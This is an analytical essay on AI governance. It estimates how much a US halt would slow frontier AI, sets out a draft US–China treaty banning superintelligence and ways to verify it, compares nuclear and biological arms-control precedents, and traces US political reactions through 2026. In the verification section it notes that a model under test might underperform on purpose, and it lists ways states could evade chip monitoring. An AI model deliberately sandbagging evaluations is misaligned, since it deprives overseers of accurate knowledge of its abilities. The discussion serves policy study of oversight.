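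If the followers can keep up the old pace by themselves, an American halt delays the frontier only by their original lag, however long the halt lasts. After a two-year halt, followers that had trailed by 7 months would be 17 months ahead of the American companies, so Congress would probably end the halt long before then. If the followers depend completely on American work, the frontier is delayed by the full two years. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on its index since late 2024. At that rate, a two-year delay equals 28 points, slightly more than the difference between the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and GPT-5 of August 2025.

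Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up if the US paused. This is an estimate of *L*, and the total delay would be that short only if Chinese companies continued at full speed after catching up.

Nobody has measured *r*, because the leader has never stopped. China's small share of the world's compute and the accusation that Moonshot relied on distillation both suggest that *r* is well below 1. China's six leading AI companies also earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. But a halt could raise *r* if customers, investors and researchers moved to the followers. The Chinese government might also spend heavily once it saw a chance to take the lead. The most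 likely result is somewhere between the fast and slow rows.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two for safety work. To gain even one year from a two-year halt, the United States would need *r* below about 0.57 if the followers trail by 3 months, or 0.71 if they trail by 7. That is possible, but a government would be taking a considerable gamble, because it could not know *r* in advance.

### What one government can contain

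A government can control the harm from AI products sold to its citizens for as long as companies want to sell there. The country where a developer works can also regulate that developer's internal tests, which is why the US government, but not the Australian government, was able to prevent a breach in Canberra.

The leading country can withhold a dangerous new capability from the public for about as long as the lag, which is currently 4 to 7 months for cyberattacks. Even a delay that short can be valuable. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The same delay would be much less useful against engineered diseases, since few countries could develop a vaccine and give it to their whole population in six months.

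No country can contain the risk of losing control of AI by itself for long. Even the leading country can delay the most dangerous systems by only a few months to perhaps a year and a half. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought American law might be enough "at least in the short term" if chip controls preserved the country's lead and companies guarded their model weights very well. A lead of 3 to 7 months hardly meets the first condition. The fourth claim therefore seems right about existential risk, unless researchers can solve alignment within about a year.

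More than one government would have to act, but not necessarily all of them. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China both stopped, the next closest developer would take a couple of years to catch up. Those two governments could therefore gain the time Amodei wants, provided each could tell whether the other had stopped.

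## Whether a treaty could be verified and enforced

The most detailed plan for letting the United States and China check on each other is a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote in 2025. Its 15 articles would ban the development of superintelligence in every country. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so they would presume that anyone who broke the treaty's training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

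### The 2025 draft

Any state could join, but an Executive Council made up of the United States and China would be in charge. The council could add members later and would act only by consensus. A technical body would coordinate inspections and could change the limits for up to 30 days in an emergency. Taiwan poses a problem because inspectors would need access to its chip factories, but China does not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest a side arrangement like the one that lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites.

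Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of training to a model that existed before the treaty. The technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

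*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with a yearly review and an enforcement agency that states would negotiate later. Keeping the same number two years later made the limit looser. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit in 2025 could match the capability of a run that used nine times as much compute in 2023. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The limits vary so widely partly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need.

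Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, governments would have to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and open it to monitoring. Large data centres could stay in place, but some smaller clusters might have to move into bigger monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving them. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them. Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips from members, which would give them a reason to join.

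The draft also bans some research, including work on better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

A member that suspected a secret site could ask for an inspection at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in any one country. The council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own site. A veto would arouse suspicion without revealing what was in the building. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to also rely heavily on their own intelligence services.

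An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then impose extra monitoring, take away AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would have to publish what they were attacking and what would make them stop, and they could not use the attack to take territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

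The treaty would have no end date. A state could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and other states could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have had years of success and experts agree that their methods work, but they leave these conditions open to debate. Under the draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to any change, so either could keep the ban in place long after the other thought it safe to end.

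### What the limits mean in chips and days

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 can do about 990 trillion useful operations a second in low-precision arithmetic. At that rate, one chip would need 32 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and 100 chips would need 117 days. The table extends their calculation to the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. At a more cautious 400 trillion operations a second, each run would take about two and a half times as long.

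| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP (needs approval) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (banned) | Time to match Grok 4's training run | Visibility if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 1,000 years | Two servers |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 160 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 16 years | Has cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 19 months | Satellites can usually find it |
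| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 58 days | Very hard to miss |

Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as the draft treaty would allow. Even Kimi K2 Thinking, which cost far less to train, used about four times the limit. The treaty would therefore stop frontier training, although people could keep using existing models.

A large data centre could break the limit in an afternoon, so inspectors would need to monitor it continuously rather than visit occasionally. But building a frontier model would take much longer. If a government expelled the inspectors and openly used 100,000 chips, it would need about two months to match Grok 4, which would give other countries time to respond.

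### Checking what chips are doing

Scher and Thiergart split verification into three tasks: finding the chips, showing that they are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that safety tests are genuine. Their estimates of development time start from November 2024, when they wrote.

| Method | How it works | Time to develop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register and inspections | Inspectors count the chips in declared data centres | Under 1 year | Governments must let them in |
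| Chips that report their location | Servers in known places time each chip's replies | 2–4 years | A state might extract the secret key that identifies a chip |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Each group can answer text queries but cannot share enough data to train a large model with the others | Under 1 year | New training methods may need less communication |
| Power signatures | Inspectors record a chip's power use during approved work, then look for changes | Under 2 years | They need temporary access to secret code |
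| Re-running samples | A trusted data centre repeats parts of the declared work and compares the results | 1–5 years | Both sides must trust that data centre |
| Sealed monitors | A processor beside each chip checks its work, and opening the box destroys the chip | 2–5 years | Its maker might build in a secret way round it |
| Model fingerprints | Secure hardware confirms that the tested model is the one in use | 1–4 years | Today's hardware may not withstand a state's attack |
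| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff report violations or reveal them under questioning | Under 1 year | Loyal or frightened staff may say nothing |

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips and a data centre can look like many other industrial buildings.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can use *compute accounting*. The operator declares what it has used its chips for, inspectors verify as much of this as they can, and both sides check whether the unexplained time is enough for a banned run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days, while 100,000 chips provide 3 million chip-days in a month, so inspectors would have to account for 99.6 per cent of the chips' time to rule out a single banned run.

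Re-running samples can catch a false declaration quite efficiently. If a tenth of the declared segments were false, checking 50 at random would have a more than 99 per cent chance of exposing at least one. But chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, they perform 50 per cent more operations than the declared run needs, and an operator could hide other work in that difference. Slow links between chips avoid this problem, because chips that cannot exchange enough data cannot train a large model together, whatever the operator declares.

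Tests of a model's abilities are the least reliable part of verification. Secure hardware could show that inspectors had tested the right model, but the model might underperform on purpose, or its developer might make it do so. Scher and Thiergart think that ruling this out may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. This is a serious problem for a conditional treaty, which would rely on such tests to trigger a halt. A ban based on compute depends on them much less.

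*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues for combining six largely independent layers of verification, so that a state that cheated would have to defeat all of them. Three layers depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies) and could start with little preparation. The other three depend on hardware, and the paper expects that states could get round them until engineers have done much more work. As part of that work, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a coded, timestamped trace of all data entering and leaving a data centre, which the operator would later have to match to its declared work. This method cannot detect chips in a building that inspectors do not know about.

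### Restricting research

Limits on compute would weaken over time if researchers could keep improving algorithms. Aaron Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on such research or make violations less likely. He leaves open exactly which research to ban.

The main difficulty is that some discoveries need little equipment. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of these advances with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so someone trying to advance the state of the art would probably need more chips and be easier to notice.

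A research ban would be easier to police while progress depended on a small group of experts. Scher puts their number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to keep in touch with many of them. He also guesses that making the research a crime would cut research effort to 1 to 10 per cent of its former level, since most people obey the law and investors would leave.

Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be best at finding secret projects. Scher suggests rewarding whistleblowers as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives people who report financial crime 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For companies that had declared themselves, he prefers to have software scan their code for banned research, with a person checking only when the software finds something. Inspectors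 would also review the methods used in every sizeable training run on monitored chips, so someone who discovered a better algorithm in secret could use it only on hidden chips.

AI that can do research would make a treaty much harder to verify and enforce. A secret project now needs both experts and chips, but it might soon need only chips and a copy of a capable model. For this reason, Scher considers unknown data centres the most difficult problem. He suggests restricting monitored chips to approved models, but nobody could enforce that on hidden chips.

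The 2025 draft treaty depends heavily on stopping AI development before existing models can do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues focused on training because the AI of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do this just by running. That assumption now looks doubtful. By September 2026 Amodei was writing that AI had drastically accelerated AI development, and anyone can download the weights of some very capable models. A treaty signed today would probably also have to control how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues admit would require more invasive measures.

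### Four precedents

The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, was stricter than any later nuclear treaty. An international authority would have owned or managed the most dangerous activities and inspected the rest, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected the plan partly because it would not give up its veto. Scher and colleagues avoid this dispute by giving the United States and China a veto each. That makes their treaty easier to sign, but it leaves the treaty's council unable to act against either country.

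Nuclear safeguards began by checking what countries declared. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency accounted for their nuclear material. Iraq passed these inspections in the 1980s while secretly working on a bomb, and inspectors learned how far it had got only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the agency's board approved a stronger protocol that lets inspectors visit more places and look for undeclared nuclear work. The agency now has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites.

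Better inspections do not guarantee that violations will be stopped. In 1992 the IAEA's samples suggested that North Korea had produced plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency was right to be suspicious, but North Korea refused a special inspection and eventually built a bomb. AI inspectors would also have less physical evidence, because a training run does not leave radioactive traces as nuclear work does.

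The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. This is a discouraging precedent for AI because a small AI cluster looks much like any other computer room, just as a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine factory.

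The Montreal Protocol worked far better. Its members reported how much of the ozone-destroying chemicals they made and traded, and restricted trade in them with non-members. Richer members helped poorer ones pay for substitutes. Smugglers sold banned chemicals in the 1990s, and some Chinese factories later made CFC-11 illegally, but production of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99 per cent. An AI treaty could copy the trade restrictions and the payments, but not the atmospheric measurements that exposed the illegal CFC-11 production, and frontier AI has no cheap substitute.

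### Better algorithms

If compute requirements keep falling by two-thirds a year, in less than six years a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit could produce a model as capable as Grok 4, and 100 chips could complete that run in four months. The technical body could lower the limit, but it would soon be trying to police clusters too small to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the part of a treaty most likely to fail as requirements shrink. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would remain more effective.

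Supporters of the draft reply that the ban on research would slow this decline. At the recent pace, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about two years. If research effort dropped to 10 per cent of its former level and progress slowed in proportion, the same fall would take 21 years. But progress might not slow in proportion, especially if AI systems did the remaining research cheaply. A single discovery can also cause a sudden drop. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut compute requirements by a factor of about seven.

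Before signing a treaty, governments could test whether monitoring only larger clusters would slow algorithmic progress. They could give several teams 16 H100s each for a year, along with the best available AI models, and ask them to reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed score. If the teams cut it by two-thirds, the monitoring would hardly slow progress. If they cut it by only a tenth, the limit would take about 22 years to weaken tenfold at that rate. The organisers would have to keep the methods secret, because publishing them would speed up algorithmic progress.

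### Hidden projects

A state that wanted to cheat would need only about one in 2,000 of the world's frontier AI chips to build a cluster of 10,000, which could match Grok 4's training run in 19 months. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

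Satellites would find some hidden data centres but miss others. One program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every one in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power 10,000 H100s need, but missed all the smaller ones. None of the data centres in the sample was concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) investigates whether states could hide data centres under the sea.

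If inspectors controlled the supply of new chips, a hidden stock would become less useful over time, because it could not grow and AI chips usually have a useful life of only a few years. A secret project would also need staff who kept quiet. If 200 people worked on it and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year is 87 per cent. The Soviet weapons programme shows that this calculation is optimistic. It employed far more people, but the state chose and watched them carefully, so their chances of speaking out were far below 1 per cent and not independent.

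A trial search would provide much better evidence of whether inspectors could find hidden chips. A cooperating government could hide clusters of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 chips, and inspectors from several countries could spend a year searching with the powers a treaty would give them. Baker and colleagues recommend similar pilots and attempts to defeat the checks. If inspectors regularly missed the cluster of 10,000, a ban would need a much larger margin of safety or stricter control of chip production.

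An audit of sales records would be cheaper but less conclusive. Inspectors could ask to see 3,000 chips chosen at random. If they found every one, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the world's chips were missing. A hidden stock of 20,000 chips would still be possible.

### Enforcement and the risk of war

The draft allows any member to use force if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. The Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many international lawyers would doubt that a training run counts as one. Members would have promised not to retaliate, but that promise would not bind countries outside the treaty, and a nuclear power might break it if someone bombed its data centres.

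False alarms are a serious danger. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons it turned out not to have, although UN inspectors were in the country and wanted more time. If one state in 40 is cheating, and intelligence agencies detect 90 per cent of cheats but also wrongly accuse 5 per cent of innocent states, only about 32 per cent of accused states would be guilty. Among states also accused by a second, independent check of the same quality, the figure would rise to 89 per cent, so an inspection before any attack would be extremely valuable.

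Today there would usually be time for an inspection. Even 100,000 chips would need 58 days to match Grok 4, and the draft treaty allows about a week for a complaint and an inspection. Two more years of algorithmic progress at the recent rate would cut those 58 days to about a week. Enforcement would then become much more dangerous, because a government might feel it had to attack before it was sure of a violation.

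Supporters can also reply that the danger of such attacks exists without a treaty, since a state that feared its rival's AI might sabotage or bomb it anyway. The draft would at least give both sides deadlines, inspections and a shared list of what was forbidden. This argument is good where inspectors can get in, but much weaker if the United States or China is the suspect, because either could veto the inspection and leave the other to choose between doing nothing and attacking a nuclear power. Removing each country's veto over inspections on its own territory would do more to reduce the risk of war than anything in the draft, though both governments might resist this change most.

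American and Chinese officials could rehearse the decisions that lead to a bombing campaign, though no trial could safely test the campaign itself. The organisers would give them ambiguous evidence about a series of imaginary data centres, some of them innocent, and count how often they recommended force against an innocent state. Frequent mistakes would be a strong reason to take force out of the treaty. Good results would be weaker evidence for keeping it, since people behave differently in a real crisis. The two governments could also let each other inspect one large data centre at 24 hours' notice, which would show whether inspectors could enter on time and learn enough without stealing secrets.

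## How governments and parties have received the argument

Any trial inspection would need the American president's support. In 2023 the United States signed a declaration that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm, but in 2026 its president called such fears a hoax. Between those years, opponents sometimes denied the risk, but more often they attacked the proposed rules or the motives of their supporters.

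### Agreement at Bletchley

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The resulting declaration mentions catastrophic harm and "issues of control", but not extinction. It recommends international cooperation but doesn't bind any government, which made it easy for the United States and China to sign the same text. A week earlier the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had warned that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. In the same speech he said that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

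The sharpest disagreement at the time was about priorities. In a speech in London on the summit's first day, Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, asked whether losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm is not "existential" for an elderly man. She accepted that AI might threaten humanity as a whole, but wanted "safety" to cover harm to individuals too.

American parties first divided over a domestic rule. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The platform objected to the order and the politics behind it, but did not mention extinction. Donald Trump had called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" that February, though he was referring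 mainly to faked videos. He revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) notes that he took more than 16 months to issue a fuller order of his own.

### Vance in Paris

At the next big summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vance said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Most of his speech was about regulation. He warned that too much of it could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and criticised European rules in particular. He also said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He did not argue that AI could never escape human control, and he did not reject all international rules, since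 he wanted regimes that would help to create AI instead of strangling it.

About 60 countries, including China, supported the summit's closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Britain wanted more substance and complained that the text was unclear about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Vance wanted less regulation. Because governments can refuse to sign for such different reasons, a refusal is poor evidence of what a government thinks about the risk.

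### The American rejection at the UN

The objection to international rules became explicit that September, when Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI, and appealed to national sovereignty. But the Trump administration could evidently accept international enforcement against a weapon it feared. A day earlier, Trump had promised the General Assembly that his government would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using AI to verify compliance.

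In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the members of its scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel has no power over developers, so the vote is good evidence that the US administration objects to the UN's involvement itself, not only to restrictions on AI companies.

### One ban, signed by left and right

In October 2025, Bengio and more than 800 others signed a call for a ban on superintelligence. It had unusually broad support, with signatories including Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

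The statement, which the Future of Life Institute organised, is only about thirty words long and does not specify who should impose the ban. A signatory could want an act of Congress, a deal with China or a treaty. This omission probably helped attract people who would never agree on a world regulator. Their signatures show that concern about superintelligence crosses party lines, but they are much weaker evidence of support for binding international rules.

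Republicans had already split over domestic law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, after 17 Republican governors objected. Most Republicans who opposed the freeze were defending the states' right to legislate, often to protect children or artists, and few of them talked about extinction.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

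Sacks concentrated on motives, accusing Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. *Regulatory capture* means getting regulators to serve a company's interests instead of the public's. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, argued that the safety lobby was a traditional ally of the left, was angry about its lost influence, and was using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country", Fortune (2025) reported.

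A month later Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had used $1 billion to manufacture public distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture. Weiss-Blatt mapped hundreds of organisations that want strict rules or a moratorium, and found that much of their money came from a few donors. They included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange. All were connected with *effective altruism*, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good. Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy, by far the largest donor, replied that it supported nonpartisan work on AI's risks as well as its benefits.

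People who assess the warnings should know about the donors' money, but the $1 billion was for studying and reducing the risk, which includes technical research as well as campaigning. Sacks's evidence that the money changed public opinion is weak. He cited a survey in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The same survey found 40 per cent in Canada and 36 per cent in the Netherlands, so American donors can hardly be the main explanation. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns. He added that wealthy people's belief in a risk is no argument against it.

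### September 2026

The dispute intensified sharply after the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added in the note, which is quoted in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026). David Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

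Four days later Amodei called for a slower pace. Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right". Altman agreed too, but said that pacing did not mean stopping and that the companies would need the government's help with international coordination.

Trump responded on 14 September with a series of social media posts. He called the idea of AI "taking over the World" and "destroying Humanity" a hoax, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped it with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. The same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles when Trump telephoned him and assured the audience that "the robots will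 not be taking over".

At the UN eight days later, Trump called international regulation of AI a "globalist scheme". He said that the people now warning about AI were the same ones who had said "we'll all be dead in 12 years because of global warming". The comparison is unfair. The 12 years come from a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel, which found that emissions would have to fall by nearly half by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C, not that everyone would die. Also, the people Trump was answering were mostly AI researchers and executives, not climate campaigners.

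Parts of the speech were milder. Trump conceded that every major technology "brings challenges, and super intelligence is no exception", according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he promised to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. Among the other speakers that day, Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil called for regulation of AI and large technology companies.

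The administration's actions in the following weeks were more cautious than its rhetoric. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". At the same event the companies accepted their voluntary accord, and Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). At its first meeting, barely a month after Trump called an AI takeover a hoax, the force commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control", or how well people can control AI models.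 It also asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up a way to report incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. In November Trump and Xi agreed on the need for "joint guardrails".

### The administration's reasons

Trump's main reason is competition with China. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he wrote. He also claimed that Xi had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Stan (2026) points out in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this. Xi's remarks about human control later that month fit poorly with the claim.

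The second reason is economic. Trump called AI and data centres "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History" and told the UN that he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution. Forlini (2026) writes in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the administration also fears a slowdown could sink the stock market. Shares slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay.

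Vance and Sacks say that responsibility lies with the developers. Vance said, "If you're building Frankenstein, number one, you should stop" (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). He took the possibility of dangerous AI more seriously than Trump had. Sacks told Amodei and Altman that slowing down would earn them goodwill, but that refusing to do so without new rules would expose "another bid for regulatory capture" or an "election-season psyop" (psychological operation).

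Trump wants the government to have power over AI companies, but he opposes rules that would also limit his own discretion. Roytburg reports that he boasted of his administration's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them and said it had already stopped Anthropic from doing potentially bad things. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The Pentagon's objection is partly a grievance about that company. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission, and his department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Michael called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini notes that effective altruism is an easy target because 70 per cent of its members lean left and most are young, white and male. But Musk and Bannon are neither effective altruists nor on the left, so attacking the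 movement does not answer much of the warning.

### The midterm campaign

Some Republicans in close races moved away from Trump on AI. Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, said "we must slow down development of AI", and Senator Susan Collins of Maine wanted to balance AI's promise with its risks. Bannon urged his party to pay more attention to the subject. On the left, Obama wrote that voluntary standards from a handful of companies would not be enough, and Sanders pressed for a ban. Forlini reports a worry that attacks on effective altruism could destroy the common ground forming between the parties.

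Most campaigns focused on issues other than AI. It ranked 22nd among voters' concerns, roughly level with crime, according to Hashim and colleagues, and Democrats kept concentrating on the cost of living. Local opposition to data centres was also mixed with concern about AI itself. In Colorado, a political committee funded by Trump attacked a Democrat for supporting data centres, although Trump was calling opposition to them a conspiracy.

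AI was more prominent in campaign finance. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates), launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. It reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. According to Hashim and Irwin, committees that favour safety rules had by then become a major source of money. One, Public First Action, had received $20 million from Anthropic, which gave Sacks's side another reason to suspect self-interest.

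The results on 3 November were weak evidence of what the public wanted done about AI, because voters ranked it very low among their concerns. They were even weaker evidence of what voters thought of a treaty, because candidates argued about data centres and the pace of development and rarely discussed who should enforce a global limit.

### Present harms

Some researchers had made Harris's complaint about priorities earlier. Days after the pause letter of March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, objected that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored exploited workers, the taking of data without permission and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted regulation to address what companies were already doing.

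Greenwood (2026) makes the objection satirically in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*. She imagines a country that ignores the danger of drones hitting passenger jets and instead funds young researchers who worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and use drones to exterminate humanity. Her point is that aviation safety came from experienced engineers studying realistic failures.

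Some evidence supports these critics, since the EU delayed its rules for high-risk uses but not those for the most capable models. But fear of extinction was probably not the cause, because companies had complained that technical standards for the high-risk rules were not ready. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi also reported in 2025 that, in experiments with more than 10,000 people, reading about existential risk did not reduce concern about immediate harms.

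The objection is strongest when two causes compete for the same officials and money, and much weaker against remedies that serve both, such as incident reports and whistleblower protection. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal was a present harm to a public service and evidence that developers do not fully control their agents.

### Rules that suit the incumbents

Others had made the charge of regulatory capture before Sacks did. In October 2023 LeCun, then at Meta, which gave away its models' weights, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of massive corporate lobbying. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, said some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. On the left, Josh Marshall writes in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* that he finds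 it bizarre for an industry to call its product essential and inevitable while warning that it may exterminate everyone.

Rules can favour large companies. An audit costing $20 million a year would take 0.2 per cent of revenue at a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 40 per cent at one with $50 million. At California's $500 million revenue threshold it would take 4 per cent, so exempting smaller developers solves much of this problem.

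International rules make the suspicion more reasonable. A national law would burden American companies and leave Chinese developers free to release cheap open-weight models, while a global limit on such releases would remove those competitors. According to Basu, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September alarm was partly a response to the threat from open-source AI.

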